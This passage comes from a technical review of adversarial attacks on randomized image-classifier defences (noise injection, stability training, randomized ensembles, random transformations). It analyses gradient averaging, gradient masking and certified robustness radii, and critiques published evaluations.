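
Li and colleagues' paper does not contain the following calculation, which tests the step from one random shift to an average over many. For a small shift d, the gradient at the shifted point is approximately

∇L(x + d) ≈ ∇L(x) + Hd

The argument depends on the second term. But Gaussian noise is symmetric, so d and −d are equally likely, and Hd averages to zero. The exact mean contains no power-iteration step at all. As with a randomized classifier, it is the gradient of the average loss E[L(x + d)], which is the original loss smoothed by the noise. For small σ, this gradient is

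∇E[L(x + d)] ≈ ∇L(x) + (σ²/2) · ∇tr(H)

where tr(H) is the sum of the second derivatives over all pixels. The extra term points to where the total curvature increases fastest, which is generally not the direction of the dominant eigenvector. If the loss is exactly quadratic, H is constant and the extra term disappears. An attack that used the exact mean would then take the same steps as plain gradient ascent.

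Averaging a finite number of draws leaves a random curvature step. Where the gradient is zero, the mean over n₀ draws is Hd̄, where d̄ is the mean of the n₀ noise vectors. Its length shrinks as 1/√n₀, but the attack cancels this by dividing by the length. The direction has the same distribution for one draw as for a thousand, so in this case averaging doesn't reduce the variance as intended. If the attacker draws the noise in pairs, d and −d, the curvature step vanishes.

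Suppose the gradient of an MNIST loss is zero at some input, and its Hessian there has one eigenvalue of 10 and 783 eigenvalues of 1. For a small step of fixed length, the direction found by one power iteration from a random start typically raises the loss about twice as much as a random direction does, but only a fifth as much as the dominant eigenvector. A second iteration would reach about 94% of the maximum increase.

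PGD can perform these iterations without noise. If the gradient at x is zero, the gradient at a nearby point x + δ is approximately Hδ. A PGD attack that starts from a random δ therefore multiplies its current perturbation by the Hessian at every step. Li and colleagues don't state whether their PGD used a random start. If it did, a zero gradient at the original image would not have stopped it.

In the 2018 version of the noise paper, Li and colleagues come close to the correct interpretation. They remark that the second-order attack is equivalent to EOT when the noise is Gaussian, but they keep the second-order explanation for the network without noise.

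#### Does the gradient vanish?

The first premise is also doubtful. The gradient is zero at a maximum inside the ball, but it can be nonzero at a maximum on the surface. In the two-input model, the worst point within a distance of 0.1 is on the surface, and the logit gap at that point still closes at a rate of 5. Even when the gradient is zero at the worst point, it can be nonzero at the original image, where the attack starts.

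Li and colleagues support the premise with measurements of gradient length. Under PGD, the gradients of their TRADES network were much shorter than those of an ordinary network, and they lengthened during the second-order attack. However, the standard l2 version of PGD discards gradient length, so short gradients need not hinder it unless they are zero. The growth under the second-order attack is also ambiguous, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss tends to lengthen as the correct class loses probability, so any successful attack could produce the same growth.

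#### Piecewise linear networks

The derivation assumes a loss with second derivatives, but the logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero within each piece. There, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss comes only from the softmax and the logarithm. With two classes, this curvature lies entirely along the gradient of the logit gap, so the dominant eigenvector is the direction that ordinary gradient descent already follows. With more classes, the dominant eigenvector is a combination of the gradients of the logit gaps.

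The second-order argument fails for the Carlini-Wagner attack on a ReLU network. The margin loss uses the logits directly, so its Hessian is zero everywhere except at the boundaries between its linear pieces, where it doesn't exist. If averaging helps the attack against such a network, it must be because the noisy copies fall in different pieces with different gradients.

### What smoothing does to flat and jagged losses

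Averaging can still help by smoothing the loss. If the loss is flat over a region much wider than the noise, every noisy copy has zero gradient, so the average is zero. If some copies land beyond the edge of the flat region, their gradients provide a slope that is absent at the original image. However, noise with σ = 0.1 rarely moves the image more than 0.3 in any given direction.

On a jagged loss, the gradient is large but unreliable. Take a single pixel with the loss

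L(x) = x + 0.05 · sin(100x)

The loss rises overall with a slope of 1, but the ripple makes the local slope vary between −4 and 6. The slope is negative at 44% of positions, where a gradient attack meant to raise the loss moves the wrong way. Averaging over Gaussian noise with σ = 0.03 multiplies the ripple by e⁻⁴·⁵, or about 0.011, so the slope of the smoothed loss stays between 0.94 and 1.06. The attack needs enough draws to benefit from this, because a slope estimate from one draw has a standard deviation of about 3.5, which averaging a hundred draws reduces to 0.35. Unlike in the quadratic case, more draws give a more accurate direction.

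Smoothing removes real detail in the loss along with the small fluctuations. A region of adversarial examples much narrower than the noise can disappear from the smoothed loss, so the attack may miss it. The attacker should therefore check every candidate on the network without noise, since that is the classifier under attack.

Averaging also changes the search for c. In the two-input model, averaging losses with σ = 0.1 raises the smallest c at which the attack reaches the boundary from 0.08 to 0.16, even when the classifier adds no noise.

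### Masked l2 gradients on MNIST

Tramèr and Boneh offer an explanation that does not depend on curvature. They compared three l2 attacks on 1,000 MNIST images at a budget of 2.0. PGD ran for 100 steps from each of 40 starting points. The Boundary attack uses only predicted labels, so misleading gradients cannot affect it. The last column counts an image as robust only if it withstood all three attacks.

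| Training | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Boundary attack | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.0% | 10.4% | 31.0% | 8.5% |
| Adversarial, l2 | 74.7% | 74.5% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| Adversarial, l∞ | 78.1% | 78.4% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| Adversarial, l1, l2 and l∞ | 75.7% | 71.8% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

On the ordinary and l2-trained networks, the Boundary attack did worse than both gradient-based attacks, as expected given that it has less information. On the l∞-trained network, it lowered accuracy 64 percentage points further than either of them. This is strong evidence of gradient masking, which hindered the plain Carlini-Wagner attack as badly as PGD. With all three attacks combined, the l∞-trained network was barely more robust under l2 than the ordinary one.

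Tramèr and Boneh found the cause in the first layer of the network. Three of its filters each have one large weight and act as thresholds on single pixels. They compute ReLU(α(x − 0.3)) or ReLU(α(x − 0.7)) for some positive α, so they output zero unless the pixel exceeds 0.3 or 0.7. The other filters have very small weights.

Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0. An l∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3, which never activates a threshold filter. The loss is then fairly flat but smooth, and PGD works well on it. An l2 attack can concentrate its budget on a few pixels and raise them well past 0.3. But the filters have zero gradient until a pixel crosses the threshold, so the gradient doesn't indicate which pixels to raise. When Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around sample images, it rose in steps, and the gradient-free attacks had succeeded in directions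 perpendicular to those PGD had explored.

They also reply to Li and colleagues that small gradients cannot explain why gradient-based attacks work well on the same network under l∞. Thresholds can explain both this and the small gains, 0.9 and 1.2 points, that Li and colleagues' own attack made under that norm.

The l∞-trained network also does not meet the definition of a degenerate minimum, which concerns the worst loss inside the ball used for training. The network resists l∞ attacks within its budget, as intended, but fails against attacks under a norm that was not used in training.

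Li and colleagues' broader claim, that multi-step training can end in a degenerate minimum, has better support for networks trained on several norms. The network in the last row of the table did train on l2 examples from PGD. It kept 75.7% accuracy under that attack but only 56.0% under all three, because it had learned the same thresholds. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports the same pattern for MNIST networks trained on several norms. They did reasonably well against gradient-based attacks but could fail against gradient-free ones. This would also explain why accuracy fell from 73.2% to 18.3% for the network that Li and colleagues trained alternately on l2 and l∞ examples.

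Noise gets past a threshold filter because some copies of a black pixel land above 0.3, where the filter has a gradient. The share of copies that do so depends strongly on σ:

| σ | Copies of a black pixel above 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | about one in a billion |
| 0.1 | 0.13% |
| 0.2 | 6.7% |
| 0.3 | 16% |
| 0.7 | 33% |

With σ = 0.2, one noisy copy activates the filters for about 7 of every 100 black pixels, so its gradient carries information about only those pixels. A quarter of the black pixels have never crossed the threshold after 20 copies, but only one in a thousand after 100. Averaging over many draws therefore helps because it includes information about more pixels, not because it approximates an eigenvector.

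Thresholds would also explain why there is no similar result on CIFAR-10. Colour photographs have pixel values across the whole range, so many pixels start near or above any given threshold. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 results fit this, although they are for l1 attacks, not l2. Two gradient-based attacks reduced their l∞-trained network's accuracy to 19.4% and 17.6%, while a gradient-free attack only reduced it to 52.7%, so there was no sign of gradient masking.

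### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most direct way to distinguish the two explanations is to repeat the second-order attack with noise drawn in pairs, d and −d, which cancels the curvature step but keeps the effect of smoothing. If accuracy on the l∞-trained network still fell to near zero, curvature could not be the reason. If the attack stopped working, that would support the second-order argument. Running the Boundary attack on Li and colleagues' networks would not distinguish the explanations, because both predict that it would succeed.

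Varying σ would test whether the thresholds are the obstacle. If they are, the attack should do little better than PGD at σ = 0.05 and improve sharply as σ approaches 0.2. Li and colleagues give neither σ nor the number of draws for their MNIST experiments. A third experiment could use no noise and leave the network's predictions unchanged, but compute gradients as if the threshold filters were always active. If plain PGD then succeeded, the blocked gradients alone would explain its earlier failure. Neither Li and colleagues nor Tramèr and Boneh report any of these three experiments.

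## What the averaged attack measured on noise-trained classifiers

Li and colleagues used the averaged Carlini-Wagner attack to test their own defence, stability training with noise (STN). They had proposed an early version in *Second-Order Adversarial Attack and Certifiable Robustness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018). STN comes with a mathematical guarantee, which can be compared with the attack's results. Other researchers ran similar attacks on networks with simpler kinds of noise, but their Carlini-Wagner results are much harder to interpret.

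### How STN trains and classifies

Ordinary noise training pairs each noisy image with the correct label. Stability training, a 2016 method for noisy photographs, instead penalizes the network when its prediction changes under noise. The loss for an image x with label y is

L(x, y) + γ · D(x, x + r), where D(x, x + r) = −Σⱼ F(x)ⱼ · log F(x + r)ⱼ

L is the usual classification loss on the clean image, r is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added to every pixel value, and γ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a two-class network gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the clean image. The penalty D is 0.55 if the network gives 0.6 and 0.4 on the noisy copy, and 0.33 if the noise doesn't change the probabilities.

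TRADES has almost the same structure, since it also penalizes a difference between the predictions at x and at a nearby point. But TRADES uses an attack to find the worst nearby point, while STN picks one at random. STN therefore adds little computation to ordinary training. Li and colleagues describe TRADES as extremely time-consuming.

At test time, STN classifies n copies of the image, each with fresh noise added, and returns the most common label. Li and colleagues used strong noise, with σ = 0.7 on MNIST and 100/255 (about 0.39) on CIFAR-10, which gives noise vectors with l2 lengths of about 20 and 22. The adversarial perturbations they tested were much shorter, but their directions were chosen to cause misclassification.

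The algorithm allows n = 1 if the user wants only a label and no guarantee. The classifier then returns the label from a single random draw instead of a vote, so accuracy under attack depends on n as well as on σ.

### STN compared with TRADES

Li and colleagues ran the averaged attack on both defences and plotted accuracy against distortion, without publishing a table. STN was slightly less accurate than TRADES when the perturbations were small and more accurate when they were large. Increasing the noise level σ likewise lowered accuracy at small distortions and raised it at large ones. The best σ therefore depends on the size of the attack, which the defender doesn't know in advance.

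STN's lead at large l2 distances may partly reflect a weakness in TRADES. Zhang and colleagues developed TRADES mainly against l∞ attacks, and l∞-trained MNIST networks can have very little l2 robustness once an attack gets past their threshold filters. If Li and colleagues compared STN with an l∞-trained network, the l2 test favoured STN.

The model was vulnerable with σ = 0, and Li and colleagues concluded that the added noise is essential to the defence. This test doesn't show whether the noise matters during training, at test time or both. If σ is also zero in training, the penalty compares the clean image with itself, so it rewards confident predictions but doesn't encourage stability. A better test would be to train the network with noise and remove it only at test time.

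Li and colleagues also looked for gradient masking with two attacks that don't use STN's gradients. They computed adversarial examples on Mądry and colleagues' network and transferred them to STN and TRADES, and they ran the Boundary attack on STN. The Boundary attack was ineffective, but this is weak evidence of robustness because noise disrupts that attack too. They acknowledge this and describe the test as a sanity check.

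#### The missing number of draws

Li and colleagues don't report n₀, the number of noisy copies averaged for each gradient. STN's curves could be nearly accurate if n₀ was 100, or much too high if it was 5.

The paper also doesn't compare the plain Carlini-Wagner attack with the averaged one on STN, so it doesn't measure how much averaging helps against a noise-trained classifier, although that help was the reason for averaging.

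The code is public, but the evaluation command takes only the dataset, the attack, the models, the norm and the attack size. Anyone repeating the experiment has to find the number of draws, n₀, inside the code. Running the attack with 1, 10 and 100 draws and scoring the results on fresh noise would provide both missing measurements.

### Networks with injected noise

In *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, Pinot and colleagues added noise to the image in both training and use, without a stability penalty, and averaged over 80 draws of the noise at every step of the attack. They tested Gaussian noise and Laplace noise, which produces more values near zero and more extreme values than Gaussian noise. Their pixels run from −1 to 1, so the standard deviations below are halved to match the [0,1] scale.

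| Data and noise | Clean accuracy | Carlini-Wagner, 60 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 95.8% | 3.4% | 38.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian, σ = 0.005 | 95.4% | 29.4% | 40.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace, σ = 0.005 | 95.5% | 31.3% | 38.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian, σ = 0.25 | 82.4% | 52.3% | 58.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace, σ = 0.25 | 84.6% | 49.4% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet, Gaussian, σ = 0.05 | 62.5% | 30.1% | 6.1% |

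The noise appears to raise accuracy greatly under both attacks on CIFAR-10. However, there are strong reasons to doubt both columns.

#### PGD had too few steps

The CIFAR-10 network without noise kept 38.4% accuracy under PGD at an l∞ budget of 0.03, although an undefended network should keep almost none. Araujo and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, later reported 0% for the same architecture at a budget of 0.031.

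The attack was also still improving when it ended. Against Gaussian noise with σ = 0.16, accuracy was 72.0% after 10 steps, 64.1% after 15 and 56.6% after 20. When Araujo and colleagues tested Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25, PGD reduced accuracy to 23%, compared with the 58.7% in the table.

#### The Carlini-Wagner attack may have stopped at the boundary

Pinot and colleagues report Carlini-Wagner accuracies without giving an l2 budget. Without one, the attack should succeed on every image, whatever the defence. The remaining accuracy then depends on how often fresh noise restores the correct label, which is not the same as robustness.

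An attack that averages logits with κ = 0 ends at the decision boundary, where a single pass is right about half of the time. It would leave roughly half of the clean accuracy even if the boundary were very close to the image. On ImageNet, half of the clean accuracy is 31%, and Pinot and colleagues measured 30.1%. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, half is about 41–42%, and they measured around 50%. Noise can restore more than half of the correct labels if the adversarial region is narrow.

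The results for the weakest noise support this explanation. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, little more than one of the 255 pixel levels, raised accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack from 3.4% to 29.4%. Under PGD, which has a fixed budget, accuracy rose only from 38.4% to 40.8%. A real gain in robustness as large as the first should have been visible under both attacks.

Accuracy also rose when the Carlini-Wagner attack ran for longer:

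| Noise, σ = 0.005 | 20 steps | 50 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 17.2% | 27.1% | 29.4% |
| Laplace | 18.4% | 27.9% | 31.3% |

More attack steps can help the defender by this measure, though they shouldn't. The Carlini-Wagner attack often overshoots the boundary early and then shortens the perturbation. The later steps move the image from well inside the wrong class, where noise rarely changes the label, back to the boundary, where noise often does.

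This is an inference from the published numbers, and Pinot and colleagues don't say whether they averaged the loss or the logits. Their printed formula also applies the margin loss to softmax probabilities instead of logits. If the code does the same, the attack may have failed on some images for the reasons Carlini and Wagner found in 2016. Reporting each image's distortion and its error rate on fresh noise would show which explanation is right.

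#### The comparison with adversarial training

Pinot and colleagues concluded that noise was competitive with adversarial training and more robust to both attacks. In this comparison, the Carlini-Wagner attack used 30 steps of size 0.01 for each of 9 values of c.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.6% | 46.8% |
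| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.16 | 87.6% | 56.6% | 51.2% |
| Laplace noise, σ = 0.16 | 89.1% | 57.6% | 50.2% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.25 | 82.4% | 58.7% | 48.9% |
| Laplace noise, σ = 0.25 | 84.6% | 58.9% | 47.9% |

The 46.8% accuracy for adversarial training seems too high for an l2 attack without a distance limit, which should leave a deterministic network with almost no accuracy. It matches the figure that Mądry and colleagues published for 30 steps of PGD with the margin loss at an l∞ budget of 8/255. If Pinot and colleagues took it from there, the last column compares adversarial training under a fixed-budget l∞ attack with noise under a minimum-distortion l2 attack, so it can't be used to rank the two defenses.

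Pinot and colleagues warn that averaging over far more than 80 draws would weaken their results. The number of draws probably matters less than the short PGD runs and the missing l2 budget, because Salman and colleagues saw no further gain beyond 128 draws, and 80 is not far below that.

### Noise combined with adversarial training

Araujo and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples while adding noise, and kept the noise at test time. They call this randomized adversarial training. Their Gaussian noise had σ = 0.25, and their uniform noise was between −0.2 and 0.2. They also averaged over the noise when attacking, but don't give the number of draws. The PGD columns are for 20-step attacks with budgets of 0.031 in l∞ and 0.83 in l2, and the Carlini-Wagner column is for a 60-step attack.

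| Training | Noise | Clean | PGD, l∞ | PGD, l2 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Gaussian | 79% | 23% | 34% | 33% |
| Ordinary | Uniform | 87% | 22% | 36% | 53% |
| Adversarial, l∞ | None | 85% | 43% | 37% | 0% |
| Adversarial, l∞ | Gaussian | 74% | 35% | 43% | 30% |
| Adversarial, l∞ | Uniform | 80% | 40% | 39% | 41% |
| Adversarial, l2 | None | 85% | 37% | 52% | 0% |
| Adversarial, l2 | Gaussian | 79% | 23% | 34% | 33% |
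| Adversarial, l2 | Uniform | 87% | 22% | 37% | 34% |

Araujo and colleagues concluded from the last column that noise protects against the Carlini-Wagner attack better than adversarial training does. The boundary effect is a simpler explanation, because only the networks with noise can return the correct label by chance. The column therefore distinguishes networks with noise from those without it, but gives little information about how far an attacker has to move the image.

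The l2 PGD column is a fairer comparison because the attack has the same budget against every network. Noise alone kept 34% to 36% accuracy under this attack, slightly less than l∞ adversarial training and far less than the 52% from l2 adversarial training. Adding Gaussian noise to l∞ training raised l2 accuracy from 37% to 43%, but lowered clean accuracy from 85% to 74% and l∞ accuracy from 43% to 35%.

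Adding noise to l2 adversarial training appears to have removed most of the training's benefit. The rows for Gaussian noise with and without l2 training are identical in all four columns, and the two uniform-noise rows differ by at most one point in every column except Carlini-Wagner. Either the adversarial training had almost no effect once the noise was present, or there is a mistake in the experiment or the table.

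The paper ranks defences by their worst result across all three attacks. By that measure, l∞ training with uniform noise came first with 39%, 16 points ahead of the best network trained with noise alone. This ranking depends on the zeros in the Carlini-Wagner column. Without that column, training on a randomly chosen l2 or l∞ adversarial example, which uses no noise, has a worst result of 40% and the same 80% clean accuracy.

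In the 2021 thesis, Araujo drops that column, ranks randomized adversarial training below training on this mixture of l2 and l∞ examples, and calls adversarial training and its variants the best defence so far.

Parametric noise injection, a 2018 method by Rakin and colleagues, also combines noise with adversarial training. It adds Gaussian noise inside the network and learns the noise's strength in each layer. Training on adversarial examples helps preserve the noise, which training might otherwise reduce to improve clean accuracy. However, Pinot and colleagues point out that work of this kind did not formally establish how much robustness the noise provides. An attack on such a network has to average over all the internal noise, and its results are subject to the same errors as the results above.

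In Pinot and colleagues' own experiments, the pattern was the same when they added Gaussian noise to the first layer's output instead of to the image. One CIFAR-10 network had 90.0% clean accuracy and 48.4% under a 60-step Carlini-Wagner attack, again not far from half.

### Certified radii

Adding noise at test time makes it possible to calculate a certified radius from the votes on a clean image, without running any attack. No perturbation within that radius can change the winner of the vote. This guarantee is the basis of randomized smoothing.

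Li and colleagues derive their radius in three steps:

1. Adding the same kind of noise to x and to a nearby image x′ produces two overlapping clouds of noisy images. The closer x and x′ are, the more the clouds overlap. The Rényi divergence measures how different two distributions are, and for these clouds it is α‖x − x′‖₂²/(2σ²), where α > 1 selects one version of the measure.
2. Passing both clouds through a classifier cannot make them easier to tell apart. The divergence between the two sets of votes is therefore no larger than the divergence between the clouds.
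3. Changing the winner requires the votes to change by some minimum amount, which depends on the shares p₁ and p₂ of the two leading classes. If x′ is so close to x that the divergence is below this minimum, the winner stays the same.

This gives a certified radius R with

R² = max over α > 1 of −(2σ²/α) · log(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2M)

where M = (½ · (p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α)))^(1/(1−α)) is a kind of average of p₁ and p₂. The larger the gap between the two shares, the larger the radius. Li and colleagues' bound was always higher than that of PixelDP, an earlier method based on differential privacy, and more than twice as high when the two shares were far apart.

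Cohen and colleagues soon found a still larger radius:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is tighter. No bound that uses only p₁ and p₂ can improve on it, because a classifier with a flat boundary at exactly this distance can produce the same votes.

The noisy two-input model is one such classifier. With σ = 0.1, it correctly labels 97.7% of noisy copies of the original input, so p₁ = 0.977 and p₂ = 0.023. Cohen and colleagues' formula then gives 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. Li and colleagues' formula gives 0.163, which is valid but about 19% too short.

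The difference is similar at STN's MNIST noise level of σ = 0.7. This table covers the case where all the remaining votes go to one other class.

| Share of the leading class | Radius, Li and colleagues | Radius, Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 1.34 | 1.63 |
| 99.9% | 1.80 | 2.16 |

The defender estimates the shares from a limited number of passes and has to allow for sampling error. Even if all of 1,000 passes agree, the defender can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true share is above 99.7%. With σ = 0.7, the formula of Cohen and colleagues then gives a radius of at most 1.92. Partly for this reason, certified accuracy drops to zero beyond some distance. A larger σ increases that distance but lowers accuracy at smaller distances.

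#### What the proof guarantees for STN

Certified accuracy at a given budget is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a certified radius larger than the budget. With σ = 0.7, STN's certified accuracy on MNIST is at least 51% at an l2 distortion of 1.4. If the remaining votes go to one other class, the formula of Cohen and colleagues extends this 51% to a distortion of about 1.7 for the same classifier.

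Li and colleagues also report certified accuracy of 69.0% at a radius of 1.58. Certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so this can't be the same classifier with the same σ and bound, though a different σ might explain it. They compare this result with a method by Wong and colleagues that certifies networks without noise. On MNIST, that method's best version certified more images, 74.6%, but had 81.4% clean accuracy to STN's 98.9%. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, STN certified 65.6% of images with 80.5% clean accuracy, while Wong and colleagues' best version certified 58.7% with 68.8% clean accuracy.

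#### Between the proof and the attack

For a classifier that votes, the true robust accuracy at any budget lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. Li and colleagues found a noticeable gap between the two for STN. They suggest that their bound may be too loose, or that stronger attacks would lower the measured accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' result confirms that the bound was loose, but it doesn't rule out that the attack was also weak.

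Some of the gap may never close, because the certified radius has to hold for the least robust classifier that could have produced the same votes, and a real network may be more robust than that. A large gap is therefore a reason to try a stronger attack, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

The proof can also help reveal mistakes in the attack. If an attack appears to succeed often inside the certified radius, it most likely counted lucky draws of the noise as successes. Comparing the attack's results with the certified radius makes sense only if both refer to the vote, because an attacker who needs only one wrong pass can succeed well inside the radius without contradicting the proof.

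Pinot and colleagues prove a guarantee for the average accuracy of single passes instead. For Gaussian noise on the image, their theorem limits the loss of accuracy at l2 distance d to at most

1 − e^(−d²/(2σ²)) · E[e^(−H)]

where H is the entropy of the classifier's output, a measure of how much its labels vary between draws. The limit is lowest when H is zero. Even then, the network with σ = 0.25 and 82.4% clean accuracy has guaranteed accuracy of only about 75% at a distance of 0.1 and 43% at 0.25. The guarantee disappears at about 0.47. At the common budget of 0.5, it places no lower limit on what a stronger attack could achieve.

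### Noise-based l2 robustness in 2026

Noise alone did worse than l2 adversarial training when Araujo and colleagues tested both at the same l2 budget. Adversarially trained networks have since improved, and in 2026 Scionis and colleagues measured accuracy of up to 77.1% at a budget of 0.5. The older results for noise injection give no good reason to expect it to match this.

Noise is still useful because it allows provable robustness guarantees. Salman and colleagues combined it with adversarial training by attacking the smoothed classifier during training, which substantially increased the accuracy they could certify on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Here the averaged attack is part of the defence, and the certified accuracy is established by proof, so its validity doesn't depend on how strong the attack was.

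Araujo still considered such guarantees too small to cover strong attacks, and noted that some randomized defences get worse as the number of pixels grows. Converting between norms shows part of this problem. A certified l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an l∞ radius of about 2.3 pixel levels on CIFAR-10, but only a third of a level on a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph.

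## Randomized classifiers on which averaging falls short

Against Gaussian noise, an attacker can reduce the random error in an averaged gradient by averaging more draws. Against some other kinds of randomness, this fails or takes too much computation. If a defence picks one of a few networks at random, even the exact mean gradient can lead to a point that fools none of them. If the defence applies long random sequences of image transformations, the gradients vary so much that a mean over ten or twenty draws is still very noisy. If it cleans the image with a diffusion model, a single gradient takes so much memory and computation that evaluators often replace it with an approximation.

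### Random choice among a few networks

A randomized ensemble keeps several trained networks and picks one at random for each query. With only two or three networks, an attacker can compute the mean loss exactly instead of estimating it by sampling. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that attacks on the mean loss can still miss adversarial examples.

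#### An example with two classifiers

Suppose the defence picks classifier A or B with equal probability, and a perturbation δ = (δ₁, δ₂) changes their logit gaps to

g_A = 1 − 5δ₁ and g_B = 1 − 5δ₂

Changing δ₁ alone by 0.2 reaches A's boundary, and changing δ₂ alone by 0.2 reaches B's. The mean gradient points along the diagonal between these two directions, where each gap closes at only 3.54 per unit of distance. An attack that follows the mean gradient reaches both boundaries together at (0.2, 0.2), a distance of 0.283.

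With an l2 budget of 0.25, the attack stops short of both:

| Perturbation | Gap of A | Gap of B | Mean cross-entropy | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0) | −0.25 | 1 | 0.570 | 50% |
| (0.177, 0.177) | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.637 | 100% |

The diagonal point has the highest mean loss in the ball but fools neither classifier, so a better optimizer or more random restarts would not help. Dbouk and Shanbhag also found that restarts did not help against a CIFAR-10 ensemble at an l2 budget of 0.5, where averaged PGD left 69.2% accuracy without restarts and 70.1% with ten.

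The Carlini-Wagner attack on averaged margin losses has the same problem. If c is below 0.16, the attack stops before either boundary, and if c is larger, it ends at (0.2, 0.2). No value of c leads to the shorter perturbation, of length 0.2, that fools one classifier. If the target is a 50% error rate, the attack overstates the minimum distortion by 41%.

The result is worse if the two gradients are opposite, for example if g_B = 1 + 5δ₁. Every move that closes one gap widens the other by the same amount. The mean margin loss is constant between the two boundaries, so the Carlini-Wagner attack never leaves the original image, whatever c is. Dbouk and Shanbhag use such a pair to prove that averaged PGD can fail even when an adversarial example exists. Their proof requires PGD to start exactly midway between the boundaries. A random start would usually let PGD escape with cross-entropy, which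 gives more weight to the smaller gap, but not with the margin loss.

#### Attacking one network at a time

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, handles the networks separately. In each iteration it goes through them from the most to the least likely and does the following:

1. It treats the network as linear around the current image, as DeepFool does, and computes the direction and distance to the nearest boundary.
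2. If that boundary is within reach, it adds enough of this direction to the current step to cross it.
3. It rescales the step to a fixed length and projects the whole perturbation back into the allowed ball.
4. It keeps the change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise.

In the example with perpendicular gradients and a budget of 0.25, ARC moves straight to (0.25, 0), which fools A and halves the accuracy. For linear classifiers with two classes, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC always finds an adversarial example if all the members classify the original input correctly and some perturbation within the budget fools at least one of them.

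ARC is not guaranteed to find the best perturbation. With a budget of 0.3, a single pass of ARC tries (0.3, 0) and then about (0.13, 0.27), each of which fools one classifier. The averaged gradient leads to (0.212, 0.212), which fools both. An evaluator should therefore run both attacks and keep the more damaging result for each image.

#### What the attacks measured

The main experiments used boosted adversarial training, a 2020 method by Pinot and colleagues that builds a randomized ensemble of two networks. The first is trained with ordinary adversarial training, and the second is trained on adversarial examples for the first. The second has almost no robustness to attacks on itself, and the ensemble uses the first about 90% of the time. The l2 budget is 0.5, and the l∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

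| Data and norm | First network, PGD | First network, ARC | Ensemble, averaged PGD | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 62.4% | 61.1% | 69.2% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ | 45.7% | 42.4% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet, l2 | 47.6% | 46.0% | 49.6% | 42.1% |
| ImageNet, l∞ | 24.3% | 21.0% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The ensemble appears more robust than its first network alone under averaged PGD, but it is less robust under ARC in every row. On CIFAR-10 in l∞, though, the difference is under 2 points when ARC attacks both.

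Dbouk and Shanbhag also ran the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack on the l2-trained CIFAR-10 ensemble. They say there are three versions but describe four: attacking a network picked at random, attacking only the first network, averaging the margin losses, and averaging the logits. They used Foolbox with its default κ, step size and search over c, but ran only 50 iterations for each value of c. They suggest projecting the final perturbation onto the l2 ball. In the two-classifier example, this would turn a success at (0.2, 0.2) into a failure at a budget of 0.25.

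The paper plots these results as curves without giving the numbers. ARC lowered accuracy more than every Carlini-Wagner version did, by around 20 points when the ensemble picked the first network between 50% and 90% of the time. Whether the attack averaged losses or logits made little difference. When the first network's probability was 80% or more, attacking it alone worked better than averaging.

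Fifty iterations is very few for this attack, so we can't attribute its poor results to averaging alone. The l2 comparison with PGD is cleaner because ARC and PGD both took 20 steps of the same size.

Averaging hurts the attack most when the networks have different weaknesses. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks trained to be vulnerable in different directions. Each kept about 87% accuracy on adversarial examples made for the others but none on examples made for itself. At an l∞ budget of 8/255, the ensemble kept 43.4% accuracy under averaged PGD and 14.9% under ARC. The two attacks gave similar results on networks trained independently with ordinary adversarial training. Combining eight of these networks raised robust accuracy by less than 3 points.

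### Large sets of random transformations

Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a 2019 defence by Raff and colleagues, applies randomly chosen image transformations in random order and with random strengths. The transformations include added noise, blurring, colour changes, cropping and JPEG compression. Some have no usable derivative, so Raff and colleagues trained a small network to approximate each transformation and computed gradients through these networks.

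In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT and attacked it with 40 steps of averaged PGD at an l∞ budget of 16/255. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Both versions in the table had a clean accuracy of about 88%.

| Gradient through the transformations | Full BaRT | Differentiable transformations only |
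|---|---|---|
| Imitation networks | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Treated as if they changed nothing | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, imitation elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact | – | 26.1% |

Using the imitations worked worse than ignoring the transformations. One reason is that each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, while a crop can move pixels much further in a 224 × 224 image. Averaging more draws does not fix this, because the mean of many wrong gradients is usually also wrong.

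#### Reducing the variance

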